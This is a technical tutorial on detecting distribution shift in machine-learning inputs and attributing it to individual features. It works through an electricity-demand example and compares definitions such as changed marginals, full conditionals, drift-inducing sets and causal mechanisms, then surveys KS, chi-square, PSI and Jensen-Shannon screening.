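# Attributing Distribution Shift to Individual Input Features

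## The problem and the concepts it needs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, rare values may become common, or two variables that used to rise and fall together may stop doing so. Many statistical tests can detect a shift. Attributing the shift, which is harder, means finding which of the model's input variables, or *features*, are responsible for it.

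Suppose an electricity supplier uses a model to forecast each household's demand for the next day. The input table has 200 columns, including recent meter readings, indoor and outdoor temperature, tariff, floor area and age of the building. A monitoring program compares last week's rows with the training data and raises an alarm because the inputs no longer follow the distribution from which the model learned. The alarm gives only a single number, so an engineer has to decide which of the 200 columns to investigate first.

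Her next step depends on what she finds. If an outdoor thermometer has stuck at 4 degrees, somebody has to replace it. If new meter software reports watt-hours where the old version reported kilowatt-hours, dividing by 1,000 fixes the column. The readings may also be correct, and the supplier may have acquired 30,000 customers in small flats, a kind of household that is rare in the model's training data. In that case the model needs new training data. Or some customers may be stealing electricity and replaying last month's readings to hide it. Retraining on last week's data would be sensible for the flats but a mistake if the cause is the thermometer or theft, because the model would learn from false readings.

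*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented hospital case that illustrates the same point. A model that predicts sepsis loses accuracy at a second hospital, and investigators see that the inputs there are distributed differently. They try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but it helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different data in each, and the right repair is to calibrate the measurements. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that a wrong repair can also do harm. They note that if a hospital corrects for a changed rate of disease when the real cause lies in the images, the model's probabilities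 may become much less reliable than before.

The search is slow when there are many columns. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at Meta whose performance had dropped sharply, and whose engineers had spent several days without finding the cause. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most of them looked abnormal on at least one statistic. Many features in the most abnormal group had names related to audio, which led to the cause, a bug related to sound. This is a single anecdote from the builders of the tool that formed the group, but it shows a case where engineers already knew that something was wrong and lacked a short list of columns to check.

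### Distributions and how to compare them

Every comparison needs two samples. The *reference data* are what the engineer treats as normal, usually the training data. The *query data* are what she compares with them, usually recent data from the deployed model. The reference data come from a distribution p and the query data from a distribution q. She doesn't know p or q exactly because she has only the samples.

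We can reduce the supplier's table to two columns, weather (cold or mild) and consumption (high or low), and calculate the share of rows with each combination of values.

| Kind of row | Reference data | Query data |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, high consumption | 40% | 25% |
| Cold, low consumption | 10% | 25% |
| Mild, high consumption | 10% | 25% |
| Mild, low consumption | 40% | 25% |

The four percentages for each sample, one for each combination of values, make up its *joint distribution*. The *marginal distribution* of a feature is its distribution ignoring all other features. Neither marginal has changed here, since half the rows are cold and half show high consumption in both samples. The *conditional distribution* of consumption given the weather has changed. In the reference data, 80% of the cold rows and 20% of the mild rows show high consumption, while in the query data 50% of each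 do. *Correlation*, which measures how closely two features move together on a scale from −1 to 1, falls from 0.6 to 0.

Replayed readings have this effect. Last month's consumption has a plausible overall spread, but it does not depend on today's weather. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) study the same attack on sensor networks in *Feature Shift Detection*. An adversary who controls one sensor can replay its data from an earlier day to match its marginal distribution, but cannot match its relation to the sensors outside the adversary's control. According to *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing shifts in clinical data, practitioners typically check one variable at a time, which misses changes in the joint distribution.

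The percentages so far have been exact, but real samples vary by chance. A *two-sample test* is a procedure for deciding whether two samples came from the same distribution despite this variation. It starts from the *null hypothesis* that they did (p = q) and measures how much the samples differ. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 reference rows and 550 of 1,000 query rows show high consumption. Chance alone would produce a gap of five percentage points or more about 2.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.025, and an engineer using the customary 5% level would reject the null hypothesis. If the counts were 50 of 100 and 55 of 100, the p-value would be 0.48 and she would not reject it.

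*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference. If the true shares are 50% and 55%, the test has a power of about 61% with 1,000 rows on each side and about 11% with 100. The absence of an alert on a small sample is therefore only weak evidence that the distribution hasn't shifted.

No test has guaranteed power at a fixed sample size. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows this with an example. Suppose the query distribution consists only of 10,000 rows drawn from the reference distribution. The two distributions differ, but about 61% of the time, 100 draws from the query distribution contain no repeated row, and such a batch looks just like 100 fresh draws from the reference distribution. Guaranteeing power therefore requires some prior assumption about the kind of difference to expect.

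A *divergence* is a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. A simple divergence for the table above is the sum of the squared differences between the two shares in each row, which is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual kinds of shift are defined using both the features, X, and the *label*, Y, which is the quantity the model predicts. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of X changes while that of Y given X stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on an older population. Under *label shift*, the distribution of Y changes while that of X given Y stays the same, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than another but produces the same symptoms. Under *concept shift*, the distribution of Y given X changes, as when a revised treatment protocol changes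 outcomes for patients with the same features. These examples come from Butler and colleagues, who add that in healthcare several components usually change at once.

These distinctions matter when looking for the column responsible for a shift. Suppose that 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a fever, and that the share of patients who are ill rises from 10% to 20%. The share with a fever then rises from 17% to 24%, and every other symptom column shifts too. An engineer looking for one faulty column will find many that have changed, although every instrument works. If instead only the distribution of Y given X changes, as in concept shift, the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so comparing input columns cannot reveal the shift.

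### Why a whole-distribution test cannot name a feature

The alarm at the electricity supplier came with one number, and a common source for such a number is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, the statistic that Gretton and colleagues developed for their test. It needs a *kernel*, a function k that measures how similar two rows are. With x and x′ for rows drawn from the reference distribution and y and y′ for rows drawn from the query distribution, its square is

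MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average. The value is large when rows resemble their own sample more than they resemble the other one. For a suitable kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test will pick up any change at all, including the replayed readings that leave both marginals in place.

The drawback of this generality is that MMD² can be the same for faults in different columns. If k is 1 for identical rows and 0 for all others, MMD² is the sum of squared differences from the table. If the weather column sticks at "cold", the four shares, from top to bottom, go from 40, 10, 10 and 40% to 50, 50, 0 and 0%, and MMD² is 0.34. If the meters instead report "high" for everybody, the shares become 50, 0, 50 and 0%. MMD² is again 0.34, although the first fault calls for a new thermometer and the second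 for a check of the meters. The kernels commonly used for numerical data behave similarly because they depend on the distance between two rows, which adds up the differences in all 200 columns before the test begins.

Engineers often compress the data first, because joint tests lose power when there are many columns. Principal component analysis, a standard way to do this, replaces the columns with a few weighted sums of them. If one component is 0.6 times column A plus 0.8 times column B, and its average rises by 1.2, column A may have risen by 2, or column B by 1.5, or both by less. If A rises by 4 while B falls by 3, the component does not change, and a test on it misses the shift. Shankar and colleagues ruled out such components for alerts at Meta because an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature, and an engineer who learns that a component has an abnormal mean doesn't know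 what to debug.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton systematically compared these procedures in *Failing Loudly* (2019), using two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered the query images in known ways by adding noise, rotating and shifting pictures, removing examples of one class, and inserting adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. They then compressed the images by several methods and ran two-sample tests on the results. Some tests treated the compressed dimensions jointly with MMD. Others tested each dimension separately and compared the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of dimensions, to limit the false alarms that come from running many tests.

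The best compression overall was the set of probabilities an ordinary classifier assigned to the ten classes. Testing those probabilities one at a time detected 47% of the shifts with 100 query images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Detection varied widely around these averages. *Failing Loudly* reports that the same procedure detected faint noise in only 10% of cases, even with 10,000 images. Testing dimensions separately did about as well as testing them jointly, which surprised the researchers. But each dimension here is a class probability, so a significant result might show that the classifier now predicts "seven" more often without showing what changed in the images.

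The researchers in that work did attribute a shift once, by eye. Their tests indicated that the official training and test sets of MNIST, supposedly a random split, differ. To find out how, they trained a second classifier to tell the two sets apart and looked at the images it rated most typical of the test set. Many were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred, and a separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Visual inspection is much less likely to help with the electricity supplier's data, where a typical row is a list of 200 numbers.

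### Detection and localisation

*Shift detection* is deciding whether the reference and query data come from different distributions. *Shift localisation* is deciding which features, if any, are responsible. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) treat localisation as the step that makes repair possible, whether by correcting or removing data in a table or by fixing a sensor. They also assume that some features have not shifted. If every feature had shifted, a fault would be indistinguishable from a natural difference between the two samples.

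Suppose that 4 of the supplier's 200 columns have changed. A method that flags nothing would be right about the other 196 but miss every change, so counting correct verdicts is not enough to score a list. Now suppose a method flags 10 columns, including 3 of the 4 that changed. Its *precision*, the share of flagged features that truly changed, is 3/10 = 0.30. Its *recall*, the share of changed features that it flagged, is 3/4 = 0.75, compared with zero for the method that flags nothing. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.30 × 0.75 / (0.30 + 0.75) = 0.43, and is high only when both are high.

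A simulation by Kulinski and colleagues shows how much harder it is to localise a shift than to detect it. They generated data for 25 sensors and simulated attacks by replacing the readings of three with values that had the right marginal distributions but were independent of the other sensors. They then used one method for both tasks on a moving window of recent samples. In the network where every sensor depends directly on every other, a window of 400 samples was enough to detect every attack. With the same window, the method identified only 52% of the compromised sensors, and 59% of the sensors it flagged were uncompromised, even though it was set in advance to flag three. With a window of 1,000 samples, it identified 76% of the compromised sensors, but 54% of those it flagged were still uncompromised, and the share of detection alarms that were false rose from 20% to 40%.

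Computing scores like these requires knowing which features really changed. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which sensors she tampered with, but the data alone can be less clear about this. In the two-column table, the distribution of consumption given the weather changed, but so did the distribution of weather given consumption. Of the high-consumption rows, 80% were cold in the reference data and 50% in the query data. The thermometer was working perfectly, and whether its column counts as changed depends on which of several competing definitions we use.

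## Deciding what counts as a changed feature

Researchers have proposed several definitions of a changed feature, and these can give different lists of columns for the same two distributions. An example with three columns shows the differences and is simple enough to work out by hand under each definition.

Suppose the electricity supplier records how cold it is outside (X₁), how much energy a household's heating uses (X₂) and the household's daily bill (X₃), each measured relative to its usual average. In the reference data,

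X₁ ~ N(0, 1), X₂ = X₁ + ε₂, X₃ = X₂ + ε₃,

where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The noise terms ε₂ and ε₃ stand for the household's habits and for other charges on the bill. They are independent, and each follows N(0, 1). Then the meter develops a fault that adds one unit to every heating reading, so in the query data X₂ = X₁ + 1 + ε₂. The other two equations stay the same.

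For a set of features A, let p(A) be their joint distribution in the reference data, Aᶜ the features outside A, and p(A | B) the distribution of A given the features in B. The same notation with q refers to the query data.

### A feature on its own and a feature given the others

Under the simplest definition, feature j has changed if its marginal distribution differs, that is, if p(j) ≠ q(j). This definition has no particular author, and every column-by-column check of a table relies on it. In the example, the noise terms add up, so X₂ has variance 2 and X₃ has variance 3. The fault moves the mean of both from 0 to 1 and leaves X₁ unchanged, so the changed marginals are {2, 3}, heating and bill.

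Hinder and Hammer (2023) object in *Feature Selection for Concept Drift Detection* that, by this definition, the data can shift without any feature having changed, as with the replayed readings.

Kulinski and colleagues instead compare *full conditionals*, the distribution of one feature given all the others. Feature j has changed if p(j | {j}ᶜ) ≠ q(j | {j}ᶜ) for at least some values of the other features. To find the full conditionals in the example, start from the logarithm of the reference density, which apart from a constant is

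−½ [x₁² + (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)²].

In the query data, the middle term becomes (x₂ − x₁ − 1)². We get the full conditional of each value by holding the other two fixed and completing the square.

| Feature | Full conditional, reference | Full conditional, query |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (cold) | N(x₂/2, ½) | N((x₂ − 1)/2, ½) |
| X₂ (heating) | N((x₁ + x₃)/2, ½) | N((x₁ + x₃ + 1)/2, ½) |
| X₃ (bill) | N(x₂, 1) | N(x₂, 1) |

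The changed full conditionals are {1, 2}. The bill is no longer on the list because its relation to the heating reading has not changed. The weather column is now on the list, even though the thermometer works, because a heating reading of 2 used to go with an average coldness of 1 and now goes with 0.5.

### Features that carry a shift and features that follow it

The bill has changed, but only because the heating reading has. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020) base their definitions on this distinction in *Analysis of Drifting Features*. They wrote about data streams, where a distribution can vary continuously over time, and call any such change *drift*. For two samples, their definitions are as follows.

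- A feature j is *drifting* if p(j | R) ≠ q(j | R) for some set R of other features, which may be empty. It is *strongly drifting* if this holds when R contains all the other features, and *weakly drifting* otherwise.
- A set S is *drift-inducing* if p(Sᶜ | S) = q(Sᶜ | S), so that everything outside S relates to S as it did before. It is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is also drift-inducing.
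- A feature is *drift-inducing* if it belongs to some minimal drift-inducing set, and *strongly drift-inducing* if it belongs to every drift-inducing set.
- A feature is *faithfully drifting* if it is drifting but not drift-inducing.

In the example, {1, 2} is drift-inducing because the distribution of the bill given cold and heating stays the same. Heating alone is not enough because p(1 | 2) changes, and cold alone is not enough because p(2 | 1) changes from N(x₁, 1) to N(x₁ + 1, 1). Every drift-inducing set must include both, so {1, 2} is the only minimal set, and the bill is faithfully drifting.

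These are the same two features whose full conditionals changed. Hinder and colleagues prove in general that a feature is strongly drift-inducing if and only if it is strongly drifting. Suppose that the full conditional of j has changed, but some drift-inducing set S does not contain j. The features outside S, including j, then have the same joint distribution given S in both samples. If we also fix all the other features outside S, the distribution of j must still agree between the samples. But this distribution is the full conditional of j, which we assumed had changed, so every drift-inducing set must contain j. Conversely, if the full conditional of j has not changed, then the set of all features except j is drift-inducing, so j does not belong to every such set.

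They also prove that there is exactly one minimal drift-inducing set if every combination of values has a positive probability density. Their example of a sealed gas cylinder shows why this condition matters. Heating the cylinder raises the pressure, and they classify temperature as drift-inducing and pressure as faithfully drifting. But if pressure followed temperature exactly, each reading would determine the other, both before and after the heating. Neither full conditional would change, and {temperature} and {pressure} would both be minimal drift-inducing sets. The classification holds only if the pressure reading has some noise. A table that holds one thermometer's output in both Celsius and Fahrenheit has the same problem. If the thermometer starts to read two degrees too high, comparing full conditionals doesn't reveal the fault in either column.

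One way to explain why a working thermometer induces drift is with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(q/p) over the query distribution. For two normal distributions with the same variance v and means one unit apart, it equals 1/(2v). The heating column alone has variance 2, which gives a divergence of 0.25. Adding the bill leaves the divergence at 0.25. Adding the weather column raises it to 0.5, because knowing how cold it is reduces the variance of heating to 1, which makes the extra unit easier to detect. Hinder and Hammer use a related divergence to define a drifting feature as one that increases the measured difference when added to some set of other features. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on p(j | R).

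*On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) gives a rule for linear networks with an added offset, such as this example. The drift-inducing features are those whose own equation changed and the direct causes of those features. Here the equation for heating changed, and cold is the direct cause of heating, so the rule gives {1, 2} without any calculation.

Assigning features to these categories from samples is harder. Hinder and colleagues applied a procedure based on independence tests to six kinds of simulated network, each with 25 features and 10,000 rows. Its F1 scores were at least 0.98 for features that had not drifted, but ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 for drift-inducing features.

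### Removing features until the samples match

An engineer cleaning a table needs to know which columns she can keep. In *Consistent Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection via the Sparsest k-Subgraph Problem*, Hara, Katsuki and colleagues (2017) define the changed features as a set S that meets two conditions. The remaining features must have the same joint distribution in both samples, p(Sᶜ) = q(Sᶜ), and adding any single feature from S to them must make the distributions differ. They assume that only one set meets these conditions and call the problem ill-posed otherwise.

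In *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023), Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues define the changed features as the smallest set C such that p(Cᶜ) = q(Cᶜ). Any such set also meets the conditions of Hara and colleagues, because if a feature could be moved from C to Cᶜ with p and q still agreeing on Cᶜ, C would not be the smallest set. Barrabés and colleagues kept this definition in *Feature Shift Localization Network*.

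In the three-column example, removing one column is not enough because at least one of the two columns with a higher mean remains. Removing heating and the bill leaves only the weather, which has the same distribution in both samples. Removing any other pair leaves a column with a higher mean. The smallest removable set is therefore {2, 3}.

Here the answer matches the list of changed marginals, but the two definitions give different answers when only the relations between features change. If one meter in a large table replays old readings, every marginal stays the same, but the engineer still has to remove that meter's column to make the two samples match.

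### The longest and the shortest list

In *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*, Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) define the features unrelated to the shift as the largest set U that has the same joint distribution in both samples and is independent of all other features in both. The remaining features form the *discriminating set*. They prove that this set is unique for any pair of distributions and is empty only when the distributions are identical.

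In the example, no column or pair of columns is independent of the rest, so the discriminating set is {1, 2, 3}. The definition guarantees that no part of the difference lies outside the set, but the set can be large. Most of the supplier's 200 columns probably depend on the weather in some way, so a single faulty meter could put nearly the whole table in the set.

The shortest list in this example comes from asking where the change entered. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The *mechanism* of a variable is its distribution given its direct causes, and the joint distribution is the product of all the mechanisms. For cold → heating → bill,

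p(1, 2, 3) = p(1) p(2 | 1) p(3 | 2).

The fault changes p(2 | 1) from N(x₁, 1) to N(x₁ + 1, 1) and leaves the other two factors unchanged, so the set of changed mechanisms is {2}. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also splits by mechanism, and all 0.5 of it comes from the heating mechanism.

This answer depends on the graph. If an engineer draws the arrows backwards, as bill → heating → cold, the factors are p(3), p(2 | 3) and p(1 | 2), and all three change. Their contributions to the divergence are 1/6, 1/12 and 1/4, which still add up to 0.5. Reference data alone cannot expose the mistake, because both graphs imply that cold and the bill are independent given heating, and neither implies any other independence. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that methods for learning a graph from data generally narrow it down only to a group of graphs that imply the same independences. They recommend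 adding domain knowledge or running experiments.

The graph must also include the right variables. If the supplier does not record heating, the graph becomes cold → bill, and the distribution of the bill given cold changes from N(x₁, 2) to N(x₁ + 1, 2). The bill then counts as a changed feature, although the billing system works correctly.

### Two features and no unique answer

Once we have fixed the causal graph, each definition gives a single answer for the meter fault, although the answers differ between definitions. In the two-column dataset of weather and consumption, the replayed readings changed only the correlation, and not every definition gives a single answer even with the graph fixed. The following table gives the answers for both examples.

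| Definition | Meter fault | Replayed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Changed marginal | Heating, bill | None |
| Changed full conditional | Cold, heating | Weather, consumption |
| Minimal drift-inducing set | Cold, heating | Weather, consumption |
| Smallest removable set | Heating, bill | Either column alone |
| Discriminating set | Cold, heating, bill | Weather, consumption |
| Changed mechanism | Heating | Consumption if weather causes consumption; weather if the arrow points the other way |

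Removing either column leaves one whose marginal distribution has not changed, so {weather} and {consumption} are equally small and valid answers. Mitsuzawa and colleagues consider it a flaw that Hara and colleagues' definition accepts either column alone but not both together. They argue that the correct answer must contain both columns because the change is in how they depend on each other.

That describes the difference correctly, but it does not help an engineer who knows that one device is faulty. Whether somebody replays the meter readings or the thermometer replays its own, consumption and weather become independent, and each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the rows. The two faults produce the same query distribution, so no method can distinguish them from these two columns without a further assumption, however many rows it receives.

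### Assumptions that break the tie

She could assume that only a few features are corrupt, which requires more than two columns. Suppose the readings from three neighbouring meters correlate at 0.6 in every pair, and a thief replays old readings on meter 1. Its correlations with meters 2 and 3 fall to zero, while those two still correlate at 0.6 with each other. Removing either meter 1 or both meters 2 and 3 makes the samples match, and both choices meet the conditions of Hara and colleagues. Under the smallest-set definition, meter 1 is the changed feature because it is the smaller set to remove.

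The full conditionals of all three meters change in this case, but by different amounts. If the readings are normally distributed, the other two meters explain 45% of the variance of each meter in the reference data. In the query data, they explain none of the variance of meter 1 and 36% of the variance of each of meters 2 and 3. This is why Kulinski and colleagues rank the sensors by how much their full conditionals changed and flag a fixed number of the top-ranked sensors, instead of every sensor with a change.

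The assumption can also lead to a wrong answer. If the thief replays meters 1 and 2 together, using readings from the same past day, their correlation stays at 0.6. Removing meter 3 alone then makes the samples match, so the smallest removable set contains only the meter the thief left alone. Barrabés and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that uncorrupted features outnumber corrupt ones. They note that when the two groups are equal in size and each looks normal on its own, the problem has no solution, because even finding the correct split would not reveal which half was corrupt.

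A similar limit arises when the label also shifts. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) study a case in which the label and up to m of d features change, while the distribution of the other features given the label and the changed features stays the same. For instance, the share of customers who leave a company might rise in some states and fall in others, while the other features of customers with the same state and outcome have the same distribution as before. The set of shifted variables is drift-inducing if we count the label as a feature. Chen and colleagues show that recovering the new joint distribution without new labels is impossible in general if m exceeds half of d.

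A known causal graph also determines which feature counts as changed. Weather affects consumption, but a household's consumption does not affect the weather. The share of cold days has not changed, but consumption given the weather has, so the changed mechanism belongs to consumption. But the arrow from weather to consumption describes the actual weather, while the table holds thermometer readings. If the thermometer is replaying old data, the same calculation still attributes the change to consumption, and the engineer inspects the wrong device. Budhathoki and colleagues consider only changes that replace one mechanism with another on an otherwise fixed graph, and they explicitly exclude adversarial manipulation. The graph would need separate variables for the true temperature and the reading to cover a faulty thermometer.

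The engineer can also find one feature she trusts, for example by checking the thermometer against a nearby weather station. If the readings are correct, the changed set cannot include the weather column, which leaves {consumption}. This approach requires an outside check but no assumption about causes or about how many features are corrupt. It works only if the trusted feature is related to the suspect ones. Kulinski and colleagues point out that if all sensors are independent, there is little hope of catching an attacker who reproduces the marginals.

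### Choosing a definition for the task

The definition also affects how accurate a method appears to be. Hinder and colleagues tested Boruta, which scores features by how useful they are to a tree-based model, in this case one that predicts when each row was recorded. They used random linear networks with 35 features and a sudden offset in some of the equations. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a feature that meets the definition scores higher than one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. With offsets in three equations and a 10% chance of a link between any two features in the same part of the network, Boruta averaged 0.90 when the target was the features whose equations had changed. The same scores gave 0.72 when the target was the drift-inducing features and 0.62 when it was all drifting features. Published results are therefore comparable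 only if they use the same definition.

For **data repair**, the smallest removable set works best because the remaining columns already match the reference data. In the meter example, the engineer keeps the weather column and corrects heating and the bill. If she used the changed full conditionals, she would overwrite correct temperatures and leave wrong bills in the table. Barrabés and colleagues likewise define repair as replacing values in the flagged columns so that the joint distribution matches the reference data again, without changing the other columns. This makes sense only if the query data would have matched the reference data without the fault. Repair would be a mistake for the supplier who has acquired 30,000 customers in small flats, because it would overwrite their correct readings with plausible but false values.

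**Attack detection** needs a test of full conditionals, because replayed readings leave the marginals unchanged. Kulinski and colleagues simulated attacks on one unknown sensor out of 25. A test of marginals had a recall of 0.00 at every strength of dependence they tried. Their Gaussian test of full conditionals had a recall of 0.96 when the sensors were most closely related and 0.13 when they were least closely related. The engineer should treat the result as a ranked list of sensors that may be compromised, because uncompromised sensors related to the attacked one will also appear on it.

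For **root-cause analysis**, the engineer wants to find the mechanism that changed. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that testing full conditionals does not explain why a distribution changed, because the test conditions on all other features rather than only on direct causes. If she has no reliable graph, the full conditionals can still give her a shortlist. By the rule for linear networks with an added offset, that list contains every feature whose own equation changed, along with the direct causes of those features. In the meter example, she would have two devices to inspect, including the faulty meter.

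For **description**, the choice depends on how much detail the reader wants. The discriminating set covers every feature involved in the difference, including those that change only because others did. Because it is unique, it is useful as the ground truth in simulations. A minimal drift-inducing set is often shorter and still accounts for the whole difference. In the meter example, cold and heating together have the same divergence of 0.5 as all three columns, so an analyst can describe the shift using those two and add that the bill depends on heating as it did before.

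## Screening features one at a time

The quickest way to search the supplier's 200 columns is to compare each one with its own past and ignore the other columns. For each feature, a monitoring program measures how much the query values differ from the reference values and flags the feature if the difference passes a threshold. Some of the 200 differences will be large by chance, so the program may also tighten the threshold. Most monitoring tools use this procedure, which looks for changes in marginal distributions and needs no causal graph or model of how the columns depend on each other.

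### Statistics for a single column

For numerical features, the usual choice is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test*. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference rows with a value of at most x, and F_query(x) the same share of the query rows. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two,

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_query(x)|.

Suppose that 35% of the reference temperatures are 4 degrees or lower, and then the thermometer sticks at 4. Every query temperature is now 4, so the query share at x = 4 is 100% and D is 0.65. With n reference rows and m query rows from the same distribution, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) 5% of the time. With 1,000 rows on each side, that threshold is 0.061, far below 0.65, so the stuck thermometer is easy to detect.

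The threshold is the same for every feature with a continuous distribution. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) points out that it does not apply to features with only a few distinct values, because the distribution of D then depends on how common each value is.

For categorical features, the *chi-square test* compares the observed number of rows in each category, O, with the number expected if both samples had the same category shares, E. Its statistic is the sum of (O − E)²/E over all categories in both samples. The *G-test* instead uses 2 × Σ O log(O/E), with natural logarithms. If the feature's distribution has not changed, both statistics approximately follow a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of categories. A variable with this distribution is a sum of r − 1 squared independent standard normal variables,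 so its mean is r − 1.

In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 reference rows and 550 of 1,000 query rows have high consumption. The expected counts are 525 high and 475 low in each sample, and both statistics are 5.01. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, and the p-value is 0.025, as before.

Banks mostly use the *population stability index*, or PSI. It treats each category as a bin, or cuts a numerical feature into bins, and compares the reference share p̂ⱼ of each bin with the query share q̂ⱼ:

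PSI = Σⱼ (p̂ⱼ − q̂ⱼ) log(p̂ⱼ / q̂ⱼ).

This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from reference to query plus the divergence in the other direction. In the consumption example it is 0.010.

### Why the PSI cut-offs mislead

Potgieter and colleagues trace the PSI and its customary cut-offs to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. A PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may call for a new model. These cut-offs stay the same regardless of sample size or number of bins. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that practitioners used them without considering error rates.

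Sampling noise alone makes the average PSI positive. When the two shares of a bin are close to their common true value p, log(p̂/q̂) is about (p̂ − q̂)/p, so the bin contributes about (p̂ − q̂)²/p to the PSI. Without a shift, p̂ − q̂ is due only to chance and has variance p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). The bin therefore contributes (1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) on average, and all r bins together contribute (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With 10 bins and 200 rows in each sample, the average PSI is 0.09 even when nothing has changed.

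Yurdakul and Naranjo derived the whole distribution, and Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, extended their approach to other divergences. Without a shift, nm/(n + m) times the PSI approximately follows the chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. In the consumption example, 500 times the PSI is 5.02, almost the same as the other two statistics. For 10 bins the law gives these values:

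| Rows in each sample | Average PSI without a shift | 5% threshold | Chance of exceeding 0.10 without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.338 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | Below 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | Practically zero |

With 200 rows per sample, the cut-off of 0.10 would flag about 70 of the supplier's 200 columns by chance alone. With 10,000 rows, a PSI of 0.05 is nearly 15 times the level that chance explains, yet it is customarily read as no shift. By the chi-square law, the part of the PSI due to chance falls as samples grow, whereas Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* suggests that larger samples may need higher cut-offs because the PSI tends to rise with sample size.

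The approximation works well in simulations. Ba found a false-alarm rate of 5.8% with five categories and 100 rows per sample, and 5.1% with 500 rows. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, found rates of up to 6.1% with 200 rows and within one percentage point of 5% with 400 or more. Using the wrong multiplier causes much larger errors. Multiplying the PSI by m alone is correct only if the reference sample is so large that its shares are practically exact. In Ba's simulation with two equal samples, doing so raised the false-alarm rate to about 32%.

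Potgieter and colleagues tested the upper cut-off, 0.25, on 10 equally common categories with known reference shares. With 50 query rows, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations without a shift and in 55% of simulations with a true PSI of 0.1. An alarm on so few rows is therefore weak evidence of a shift. With 500 rows, the same shift almost never raised an alarm. The rule is designed to work this way, since 0.1 is below 0.25, though the researchers count it as a failure. However, the rule gives no reason for setting the cut-off at 0.25.

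### Empty bins and the choice of bins

If a bin is empty in one sample, the logarithm in the PSI is undefined. Some programs leave the bin out, so a category that held 10% of the reference rows can vanish without adding anything to the score. Others replace the zero with a small share, and the score then depends on the size of that share.

Deepchecks' *Train Test Feature Drift*, from an old release of that testing library, gives an example in which the reference column has 50% apples, 30% oranges and 20% bananas. The query column has 50% apples, 25% oranges, 15% bananas and 10% lemons, which are absent from the reference column. The software reports a PSI of 0.22. Using the exact shares, we get 0.23 if we replace the lemons' zero reference share with 1%, but 0.71 if we replace it with 0.01%.

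The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this problem. It averages the two samples' shares in each bin, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each sample from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. For the fruit it is 0.038, without replacing the zero. For small changes it is about one eighth of the PSI, and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends it because it is more stable than the PSI, which a single rare bin can dominate. If a category grows from 0.5% to 5% of the rows, its bin adds 0.10 to the PSI. Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that at 200 rows the Jensen–Shannon test had less power than the PSI (27% against 32%) but raised fewer false alarms.

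Nearly empty bins also cause trouble, because the chi-square distribution is inaccurate for small counts. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, the documentation for another monitoring library, warns that the chi-square test can give false alarms when a feature has many rare categories. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise an expected count of at least 5 in every bin, and preferably 10. If any bin falls short, an engineer can merge neighbouring bins or use a *permutation test*, which shuffles the rows between the two samples many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a statistic as large as the real one.

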